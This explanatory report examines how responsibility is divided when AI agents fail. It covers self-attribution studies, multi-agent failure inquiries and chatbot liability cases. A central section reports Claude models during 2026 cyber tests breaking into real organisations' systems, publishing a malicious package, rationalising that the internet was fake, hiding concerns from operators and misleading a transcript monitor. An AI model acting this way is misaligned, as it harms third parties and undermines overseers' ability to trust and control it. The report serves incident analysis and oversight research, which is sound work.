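On questions about financial reports, the trained model, ReTAS, gave the correct verdict 71.2% of the time and changed its verdict when its role changed in 12.4% of cases. The best figures among three larger models without this training were 54.9% and 18.1%. The improvement was smaller on database queries. ReTAS gave the correct verdict 61.4% of the time, against 55.6% for the best of the others, but it still changed its verdict with its role in 21.9% of cases, against 25.0%.

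The reward for a correct verdict turned out to be essential:

| Training | Excused itself only as actor: financial questions | Excused itself only as actor: database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Examples, then rewards for format and final answer | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Examples, then all three rewards | 5.4% | 10.2% |

Rewarding the model for good answers, but not for explaining its failures correctly, made it more inclined to excuse itself than it was after training on the examples alone. Ordinary training may have a similar effect, since it usually rewards finished work. Telling an untrained model to consider both points of view did not replace the training. It helped some models but made GLM-4.6 slightly less accurate.

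The larger models had not practised on these tasks, so unfamiliarity may explain part of their disadvantage in these results. The labels also record only what made the answer wrong, not whether the agent behaved well. If an agent lacks an essential document and confidently answers anyway, the failure counts as external under this scheme, even though a careful agent would have said that something was missing. The agent in the deleted-database example also acted without information it needed, which it could have got by asking the engineer.

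### Dividing credit and blame with a partner

Two parties often cause an outcome together, and an agent then has to judge its share of responsibility rather than simply choose between itself and the circumstances. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, play a game that 764 people had already played. Each player in a pair chose one of nine places to look for food. Places farther out offered more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair ended up midway between its two choices and shared the result equally. Each player then rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-point scale from 0 to 1.

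People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by an average of 0.081. The agents did the same, but by only 0.031.

That makes the agents look fairer than people, but they may just have been less willing to commit themselves. They gave the midpoint in 74% of their answers and never used the top of the scale. A player who always says "half" shows no bias and provides no information. The average also hides who was making excuses:

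| | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the safer choice | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Made the riskier choice | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

Among people, most of the bias came from the cautious partner, who took nearly half the credit when the gamble paid off but much less of the blame when it didn't. The cautious AI agents were almost perfectly consistent in assigning credit and blame. The agents that had made the riskier choice, and so had contributed most to the danger, favoured themselves more than people in the same position did.

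The agents' statements about responsibility also had little connection with how they played. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences divided credit and blame more evenly. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that overseers should not rely on such self-reports alone. However, they tested only one model and gave each agent an attitude to risk in its prompt, which may have made its behaviour more rigid than usual.

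### Questioning every agent separately

If one agent's account is unreliable, investigators could ask all the agents involved and compare the answers. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, designed a procedure for doing this after a team of agents has failed:

1. A separate model lists every component where the failure could have started, including software, equipment and people.
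2. Each agent reviews the part of the log it has access to. It writes a report on its own behaviour, what it observed about the others and whom it suspects.
3. The agents read a summary of all the reports and question one another.
4. Each agent votes privately. It can accuse one component, several or none.
5. A program adds up the votes.

The researchers ran the procedure with and without the reports and the discussion to see which steps helped. They used 121 failures from Who&When and two simulated workplaces with planted faults. One was a clinic that plans walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy, where a doctor agent might misreport a patient's pain. The other was a trading firm with twelve agents, where a news analyst might invent a corporate scandal. For comparison, a single outside judge running on the same model read everything at once and named the agent at fault.

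The table gives the percentage of failures in the simulated workplaces for which each method identified the culprits exactly. The last four columns differ only in what the agents had done before they voted:

| Setting and model | Outside judge | Read the log only | Wrote own report | Read all reports | Questioned one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 32 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
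| Clinic, GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 41 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 19 |
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 83 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 67 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 37 | 67 | 54 | 50 |

Agents that wrote their own reports and then voted, without reading anyone else's, beat the outside judge in all six rows. They also beat it with all three models on Who&When, where they scored 48–55% and the judge scored 31–40%. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine comparisons.

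Writing a report first helped most in the longer and more complicated cases. Without one, agents running on GPT-OSS 20B accused an average of 7.6 of the trading firm's 15 components. After writing a report, they accused an average of 0.5, because more than half of them accused none. Empty votes don't affect the count, and nearly all the votes that named a component were right. Much of the gain therefore came from agents casting empty votes instead of unhelpful ones. On the short Who&When logs, writing a report made no significant difference.

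Accuracy then fell sharply at the trading firm when agents read one another's reports before voting, dropping by 49 percentage points with two of the models. The cause was the firm's data feed, which supplied company results from after the date of the simulation. This was unrelated to the planted faults, but most of the agents mentioned it in their reports. Agents that voted without reading the other reports usually named whatever they thought most serious, which was nearly always the planted fault. Agents that had read them often kept their own suspect and added the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed.

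This can reverse the result, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that eight of twelve agents correctly name the news analyst and four name nobody. After reading the reports, the eight also name the fundamentals analyst, which is innocent, and the other four name only the fundamentals analyst. The fundamentals analyst now has 12 votes to the news analyst's 8, although no agent has withdrawn its original vote.

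In the experiment, 82% of the votes from GPT-OSS 120B agents and 36% of those from DeepSeek agents kept the real cause but added a component that wasn't at fault. About half of these two models' cases went from right to wrong, and none went from wrong to right. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the reports changed the question the agents were answering, from what had caused the failure to what looked abnormal. Air accident investigators also record dangers that played no part in an accident, but they list them separately from the contributing factors.

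A fall this large probably requires a harmless oddity that many agents notice. The clinic had nothing similar, and reading the reports changed accuracy by no more than about five points in either direction, both there and on Who&When. But in every setting, agents voted unanimously more often after reading the reports, in 30–79% of cases compared with 0–39% before. Someone who knew only that the agents agreed might take this for strong confirmation, when many of them had copied the same suspicion.

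Letting the agents question one another reduced unanimity but did not restore the lost accuracy. In the clinic, it made the results 13–16 points worse. It was also the step in which the models processed the most text, and at the trading firm it brought the total to roughly 80–110 times that of the single judge.

The comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage over the outside judge. The program that counts the agents' votes always names as many culprits as there really were, while the researchers used the judge's answer unchanged, even when it reported no fault at all. The judge also had only one attempt. Several outside judges voting independently might close some of the gap, so the results don't prove that agents know more about a failure because they took part in it. Neither objection affects the 49-point fall, since the researchers counted the votes in the same way before and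 after the agents read the reports.

The procedure also does not make any one agent's judgment reliable. When agents had written their own reports but not read the others, a single vote was exactly right in 5–41% of cases, depending on the model and setting. The group did better because the agents' mistakes differed enough to be outvoted, but sharing the reports made those mistakes more alike.

### Excuses and excess self-blame

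In some of the clinic's cases, the planted fault was a parent pressing the staff to schedule too many sessions. After the full procedure, GPT-OSS 20B agents correctly blamed the parent in none of 50 such cases, and GPT-OSS 120B agents did so in 5. This resembles GPT-5.1's tendency not to blame a user. When the parent was the only culprit, DeepSeek agents that voted straight from the log identified the parent in none of ten trials, while those that had first written their own reports did so in all ten.

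Models also err in the opposite direction. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested made more excuses when they took the agent's role, and Okada's agents played down their blame after taking the bigger risk. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also rate their own recent actions more leniently than the same actions shown afresh.

An investigator therefore can't correct self-reports by a fixed amount. GPT-5.1 already overstates its fault in its accounts of failures with users, so an investigator who assumed that all agents make excuses, and assigned each somewhat more fault than it admitted, would make that error worse. The direction of the error seems to depend on whether the model's role is participant or auditor, whether the other party is a person or another agent, and what the model has just read.

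Suppose the engineer in the deleted-database example asks the agent why it deleted the company's data. An agent with GPT-5.1's habits would probably accept all the blame and might not mention the over-broad credential. If another agent had supplied that credential, the agent might be much more willing to mention it. If it had just read several colleagues' complaints about the hosting company, it might list the missing confirmation step as a cause because they had, without considering how much difference the step would have made. The agent could give all three accounts in good faith. The log would be the same each time, and would show that the agent had received the database's name before it sent the delete command.

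## Two accounts of the 2026 Claude security-test incidents

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests that Anthropic had told them were simulations. Anthropic has explained the incidents twice, on July 30 and September 9, and the two accounts differ on how much the models' conduct contributed. The first relied mainly on the models' chains of thought. For the second, Anthropic also re-ran the models with altered evidence and questioned them partway through their tasks.

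### What happened

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic runs them before releasing a model to find out how well the model can hack, so it switches off the safeguards that normally block such work. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew the models could reach the internet.

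| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it deleted a user's account and later lost access |
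| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used a credential leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target and broke into a real company's system nearby | It recognised the company and stopped |

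Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. BTW Media warned that turning three incidents in 141,006 runs into a rate would be false precision. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

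### What each party contributed

Irregular's environment had the open connection, and Irregular chose the fictional company name that matched a real website. Anthropic did not check every route to the internet before testing began, and its prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden data. Neither company watched the logs closely enough to catch the problem early.

Some of the tests had become impossible to complete. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but another misconfiguration kept the command for doing so from working. Being unable to finish or stop gave a model more reason to look elsewhere.

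The open connection was a but-for cause in all four cases, since Anthropic believes that none would have happened in a sealed environment. But it does not explain why a model would attack whatever it found. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, but the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Record reported that AISI accepted that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled this, but said it had not expected such severe behaviour.

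### From July to September

In July, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to the incidents and that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic reasoned that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulated.

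Anthropic was generous to Irregular in taking on all the fixes, but doing so did not establish who was at fault. It also accepted responsibility for its testing while judging its models fairly favourably. Anthropic can close an open connection much more easily than it can retrain a model that reasons its way into an attack, and the connection would probably worry customers less.

The July account did criticise the models. It reported that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic said the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. Anthropic already had several of the facts that later counted against the models, but interpreted them differently.

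By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to define the scope of each exercise, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A false statement that a model has no access gives it a reason to treat the real internet as fake, while the instruction applies whether or not it has access.

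In its September account, Anthropic withdrew its July judgment. It found that the models had reasoned with bias, interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the first analysis.

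Anthropic attributes the first error to haste and to trust in the models' stated beliefs, and neither depends on a blameless approach. An investigator determined to find a culprit could have made the same mistake if they had to publish within a week. In the July account, Anthropic assumed the models' stated beliefs were sincere, much as Google assumes good intentions in its postmortems, but Anthropic could have dropped that assumption and still promised not to blame anyone.

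### Re-running the models

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers took the record of an incident, stopped it at a chosen point, changed something the model had seen and let the model continue. They repeated this many times and compared how often the model took the harmful action. This directly tests which factors made a difference, whereas air accident investigators usually have to judge that from a single crash.

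In re-runs with Mythos 5, the researchers made the internet look more obviously real just before the model committed to publishing its package. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, much the same as before. In one re-run, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after writing that the index looked real or else was a very complete simulation.

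This undermines the July explanation. If the model had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, making it doubt this should have reduced the attacks. But its beliefs did matter once the evidence was beyond doubt. When researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Mythos 5 seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain it would harm someone, while a careful person would have stopped when seriously in doubt.

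Opus 4.7 already thought its target was real, so more evidence of that made little difference. What mattered was whether it had permission:

| What researchers added | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

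With the notice, nearly all the remaining actions were read-only. The lack of a clear prohibition was therefore a contributing factor, at least from this point in the run.

The most encouraging part of the July account was the internal model's decision to stop, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But when researchers replayed the model from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

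The same model behaved much better when researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, such as a fault in the environment. In re-runs from the point where it had lost its target, it always abandoned the task within four turns. In re-runs from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time. So the lack of this option also contributed, and the testers could have provided it.

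In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. To test whether such a statement keeps working over time, researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A limit set at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions might therefore have lost its effect early on. But the researchers gave the reminder when the model was already close to harmful actions, and a limit in the original prompt might have stopped it from starting.

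Anthropic warns that these re-runs do not perfectly reproduce the original environment. They also start from transcripts in which the model may already be misbehaving, which could encourage it to continue. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

Resampling also shows what changes a model's behaviour but doesn't establish the model's motive. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls establishing motive the central difficulty of such investigations, because many motives can produce the same action. It lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more benign explanations, such as a model mistaking a test for an attempt to trick it. The essay classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without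 realising. Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to put in either category. The model may not have known that its target was real, but it never systematically tested this, which Anthropic calls negligent.

### Questioning the models

Researchers also paused the transcripts and asked the models what they were doing. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published it, it almost never did, even though evidence that the internet was real had grown.

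Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the question described its answer as a private note that no operator would see. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

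The private-note result suggests that the model held back some concerns from its operators. Anthropic says the effect is not large, and even in private the model usually denied any possible harm. The contradictory answers are stronger evidence because they cannot all be honest reports of the same belief, but they don't show which answer, if any, was honest.

The internal model admitted bias much more readily. When researchers questioned it after its deliberation, it admitted at least some bias in every answer and admitted it fully in 60%. In 28%, it also changed its conclusion and accepted that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 initially said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the company. When researchers asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had none.

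The questions were leading, which makes these admissions less convincing. In one example, the researcher told the internal model that it had explained away signs that its situation was real, then asked whether this was biased. The laboratory studies of self-judgment found that some models readily accept blame when a user is involved, so the models here may just have been agreeing with the researcher. Anthropic warns that the wording of its questions affected the answers.

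A comparison that does not depend on admissions supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1%. For the internal model's deliberation, the figures were 66% and 31%. Part of each gap has an innocent explanation, since the copies had not seen a prompt telling them that they had no internet access. But giving a false statement in the prompt this much weight, against hours of contrary evidence, is still bad reasoning.

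Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools detected a signal that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the tools can produce plausible descriptions of things that aren't there.

The model's reasoning misled an automated reviewer as well. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Reasoning could also help the monitor, which would probably have missed the internal model's attack if that model had not remarked on the harm. A reviewer might do best to judge the actions first and then read the explanation.

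### Why Mythos 5 behaved worst

Anthropic then looked for causes in its own training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic considered the difference normal variation and released the model. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it has not found a single root cause.

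In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, while the older Opus 4.7 did so in 22%. These rates do not show the steady improvement in more advanced models that Anthropic had suggested in July. The newer models caused severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they could behave better or worse on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being in a test.

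### What the three practices would record

Each practice would keep a different record of the same contributions:

| Contribution | Comparative fault | Contributing factors | Blameless postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | Which company had a duty to check it, and each one's share | A factor in all four incidents | How the two companies came to misunderstand each other |
| Weak checks and monitoring | Whether a reasonable tester would have done more | A factor, because earlier detection could have prevented later incidents | What staff expected the checks to catch |
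| Prompts without limits on scope | Part of Anthropic's share | A factor, supported by resampling | Why the prompts seemed adequate at the time |
| The models' reasoning and persistence | Evidence about Anthropic, since a model cannot be liable | A factor, described without judgment | What the models took the evidence to mean |

A court would divide responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular, and perhaps the injured organisations, some of which had weak passwords. Deciding who is responsible for the models would be easier than in the deleted-database example, because Anthropic both developed them and ran the tests. The September account would help a claimant far more than the July one, because it shows that Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both behaviours and that it chose the version of Mythos 5 without the extra training. Both facts bear on how aware Anthropic was of the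 risk. Irregular's lawyers could cite them too, along with Anthropic's offer to act as if it alone were responsible.

Accident investigators would also include the training decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as a misleading prompt, and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The Claude incidents had causes of all three kinds. Investigators would probably avoid the word "reckless" and write that the model continued after noting that its target might be real.

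The July account was close to a blameless postmortem and led to useful fixes. In September, Anthropic instead used words such as "reckless" and "negligent". Just culture reserves punishment for recklessness, but Anthropic responded with more training, better monitoring and new tests, including one that can't be solved within the permitted scope. It found fault with the models' conduct and used that finding to set a standard for later models.

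### Outside criticism and METR's investigation

Some critics thought Anthropic had assigned too much of the responsibility to the model from the start. Marcus, in *Three reactions to Anthropics's latest apologia*, quotes the investor Bill Gurley: "Old days: 'Mistakes were made'; new days 'Claude did illegal things'." Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, argues that human error allowed the incidents, because Anthropic had not double-checked its test environments. Human error does explain the open connection, but the resampling results show that the models' conduct also needs explaining. Gurley's joke is a fair warning about wording, since a sentence with Claude as its subject can be accurate and still leave out the company that ran the test.

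Others objected to how Anthropic described its own failings. TechSpot called the August post a mea culpa in "corpo-speak". noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the September account contradicts the July explanation. Anthropic acknowledged the reversal itself, which is to its credit, and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. But Anthropic was still explaining its own product's failure, and had a commercial interest in showing that its newer models had improved.

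An outside investigation would help with that. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had urged companies to log such incidents and allow independent inquiries into their root causes, including the "motives" behind an agent's actions, The Decoder reported. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the September account remains the fullest explanation.

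Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention who controls what METR can publish. The terms of METR's other recent work at Anthropic have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing, and they expect different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. In aircraft accident investigations, by contrast, the manufacturer can comment on the investigator's draft but has no right to redact the evidence.

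## What an AI system should say about its own part

Anthropic took six weeks to correct its first account of the Claude incidents, but an AI agent rarely has that long. The engineer in the deleted-database example will ask within minutes what happened, and a customer, an insurer or a judge may later read the agent's reply.

The agent could answer in at least five ways. It could assign percentages of fault, list contributing factors, or write an account that blames no one. It could report the facts and any standard it broke, and let someone independent divide the responsibility. Or it could refuse to discuss its responsibility, on the grounds that only people and firms can be responsible.

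### Percentages, factors and blameless accounts

People who favor percentages assume that shares of responsibility exist and that the agent is well placed to estimate them. They can add that anyone dividing a loss will eventually need numbers. Saying "I was 40% responsible" also commits the agent to a specific share of the $200,000, whereas "I made a serious mistake" is compatible with almost any share.

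Nobody can check an AI agent's claim that it was 40% responsible for a failure. A weather forecaster can compare hundreds of estimated chances of rain with what happened, but an agent has no record of true shares of responsibility to learn from. The main methods of calculating shares disagree, and models tend to judge a failure more leniently when they play the agent involved. Readers may still mistake the percentage for a measurement.

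An agent that lists contributing factors, including its own, doesn't have to rank anyone, on the premise that preventing the next failure matters more than comparing the parties. But people trust air accident reports partly because the investigators work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer. An agent reporting on itself isn't independent, and each factor it adds makes its own look smaller. It could add that the request was brief and that the two databases had similar settings. Both might be true and might count as contributing factors under ICAO's broad definition.

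The blameless approach relies on people giving fuller accounts when nobody will punish them. The engineer may stop volunteering details after reading "the engineer carelessly gave me too much access", so the agent has good reason to be gentle. But this is a poor reason for the agent to omit its own breach, because a kinder tone does not change what its training rewarded. The agent could describe other people's acts without judging them and state its own failings plainly, though criticising only itself may draw attention away from the companies that built and deployed it.

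Under the fourth answer, the agent acts as a witness and reports what it did, what it knew at the time, what difference its conduct made, and any standard it broke. Logs can often support these statements, but they can't show a percentage of responsibility. Audita's verdict contains similar information but relies on signed messages instead of the agent's word.

This answer assumes that an independent body will eventually decide the shares, but often none will. Firms settle many disputes privately, and the agent's report may be their main evidence. If the agent admits its own breach and doesn't mention anyone else's, the report influences how the firms divide responsibility, even if it doesn't state a number.

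### The responsibility gap

The fifth answer starts from the fact that an AI agent cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence. The law firm Baker Botts links this to a 1979 IBM remark that computers cannot be held accountable, and concludes that the people and organisations behind them must be held accountable instead.

But it may also be unfair to hold those people responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary product specifies how it will behave, and someone who uses it as specified takes over control. If a burning candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.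 A machine that keeps learning has no fixed specification, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she or he misses a meeting, which causes a considerable financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

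Matthias mentions in a footnote the reply that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different point, but it matters for the deleted database. The developer needed to foresee only that an agent with broad access would sometimes act on the wrong target, not that it would delete this particular database. It could have tested for such errors before release. People also chose the credential and designed the delete command, so they had considerable control over the risk even if they had none over the agent's decision.

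The case for a gap is more convincing with the thousand purchasing agents that together caused a shortage, since no firm could have tested their combined effect. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

Even if Matthias is right, the agent should speak up, because the engineer needs to know about the mismatched name no matter who is held liable. Matthias notes that holding people responsible can mean expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, or thinking that they deserve resentment, censure or praise. An agent can give an explanation, however imperfect, without deserving resentment.

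The agent can also report that it broke a standard without claiming to be a moral agent, just as a lift can fail a safety inspection without being morally at fault. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. Similarly, "I acted outside my instructions" can describe what the agent did without implying that it is morally responsible.

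### Who absorbs the blame

If the agent doesn't discuss its own conduct, readers may blame whichever person was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how someone with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

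One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

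Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage concentrated on them and neglected the people who had designed the control room or put off repairs. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France 447. These cases show that the people nearest the accident attracted much of the attention, but they don't show exactly how much blame those people deserved.

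The engineer is the nearest human in the deleted-database example. Suppose the agent reports only that "the credential supplied by the engineer permitted the deletion". This is true, but a manager who reads nothing else will probably blame the engineer.

The opposite worry is that an apologetic AI will take blame that belongs to its maker. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an order against Elon Musk's company xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received tax money. *LG Hamburg* reports that when heise online tested Grok afterwards, it answered correctly but mentioned its own false claim only when asked. It then wrote, "As xAI's AI, I respect applicable law and adjust my responses accordingly."

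The order was against xAI, which controls how Grok behaves, but that reply could give the impression that Grok itself had been taken to court and had changed its behaviour. The test does not show that the reply misled anybody, but a company could benefit from a product that apologises in its place.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes the rule "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." An agent that followed this rule would not write "this will not happen again", because only its developer can retrain it and only the customer can restrict its credentials.

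Burgess argues from the same principle, more controversially, that whoever can refuse a request is responsible for accepting it, and that this could include AI agents when investigators cannot trace a decision to a particular person. In the deleted-database example, the agent would be responsible for sending the command and the hosting company's system for allowing it. But Burgess also gives the user final responsibility for using the service, and the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent. The scheme identifies everyone who could have stopped the deletion but does not divide the $200,000 among them.

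### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later cases

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused the application, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

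According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The case is now famous for Air Canada's supposed claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a BBC article that attributes Rivers's wording to the airline itself.

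Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) points out that the tribunal seems to have had no evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore dismissed an unsupported assertion, and did not have to consider a developed argument like Matthias's.

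A German court rejected a similar defence in May 2026. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had credited the clinic's two managing directors with specialist titles they did not hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The clinic argued that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026), but the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making the claims. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

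Later that month, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in response to searches. Two of these had falsely associated a publisher with subscription scams. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, none of the linked pages contained the false claims, so the publisher had no website operator to sue. The judges reasoned that victims would lack adequate legal protection if Google was not fully answerable either. They treated this as a reason to hold Google directly liable, since it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

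Matthias thinks it unjust to hold a company responsible for output it could not predict. The Munich judges held the company responsible anyway, because they thought it worse to leave the victim without a remedy and considered the company's control over the system as a whole sufficient. Their ruling is preliminary and open to appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the judges' position from different branches of law.

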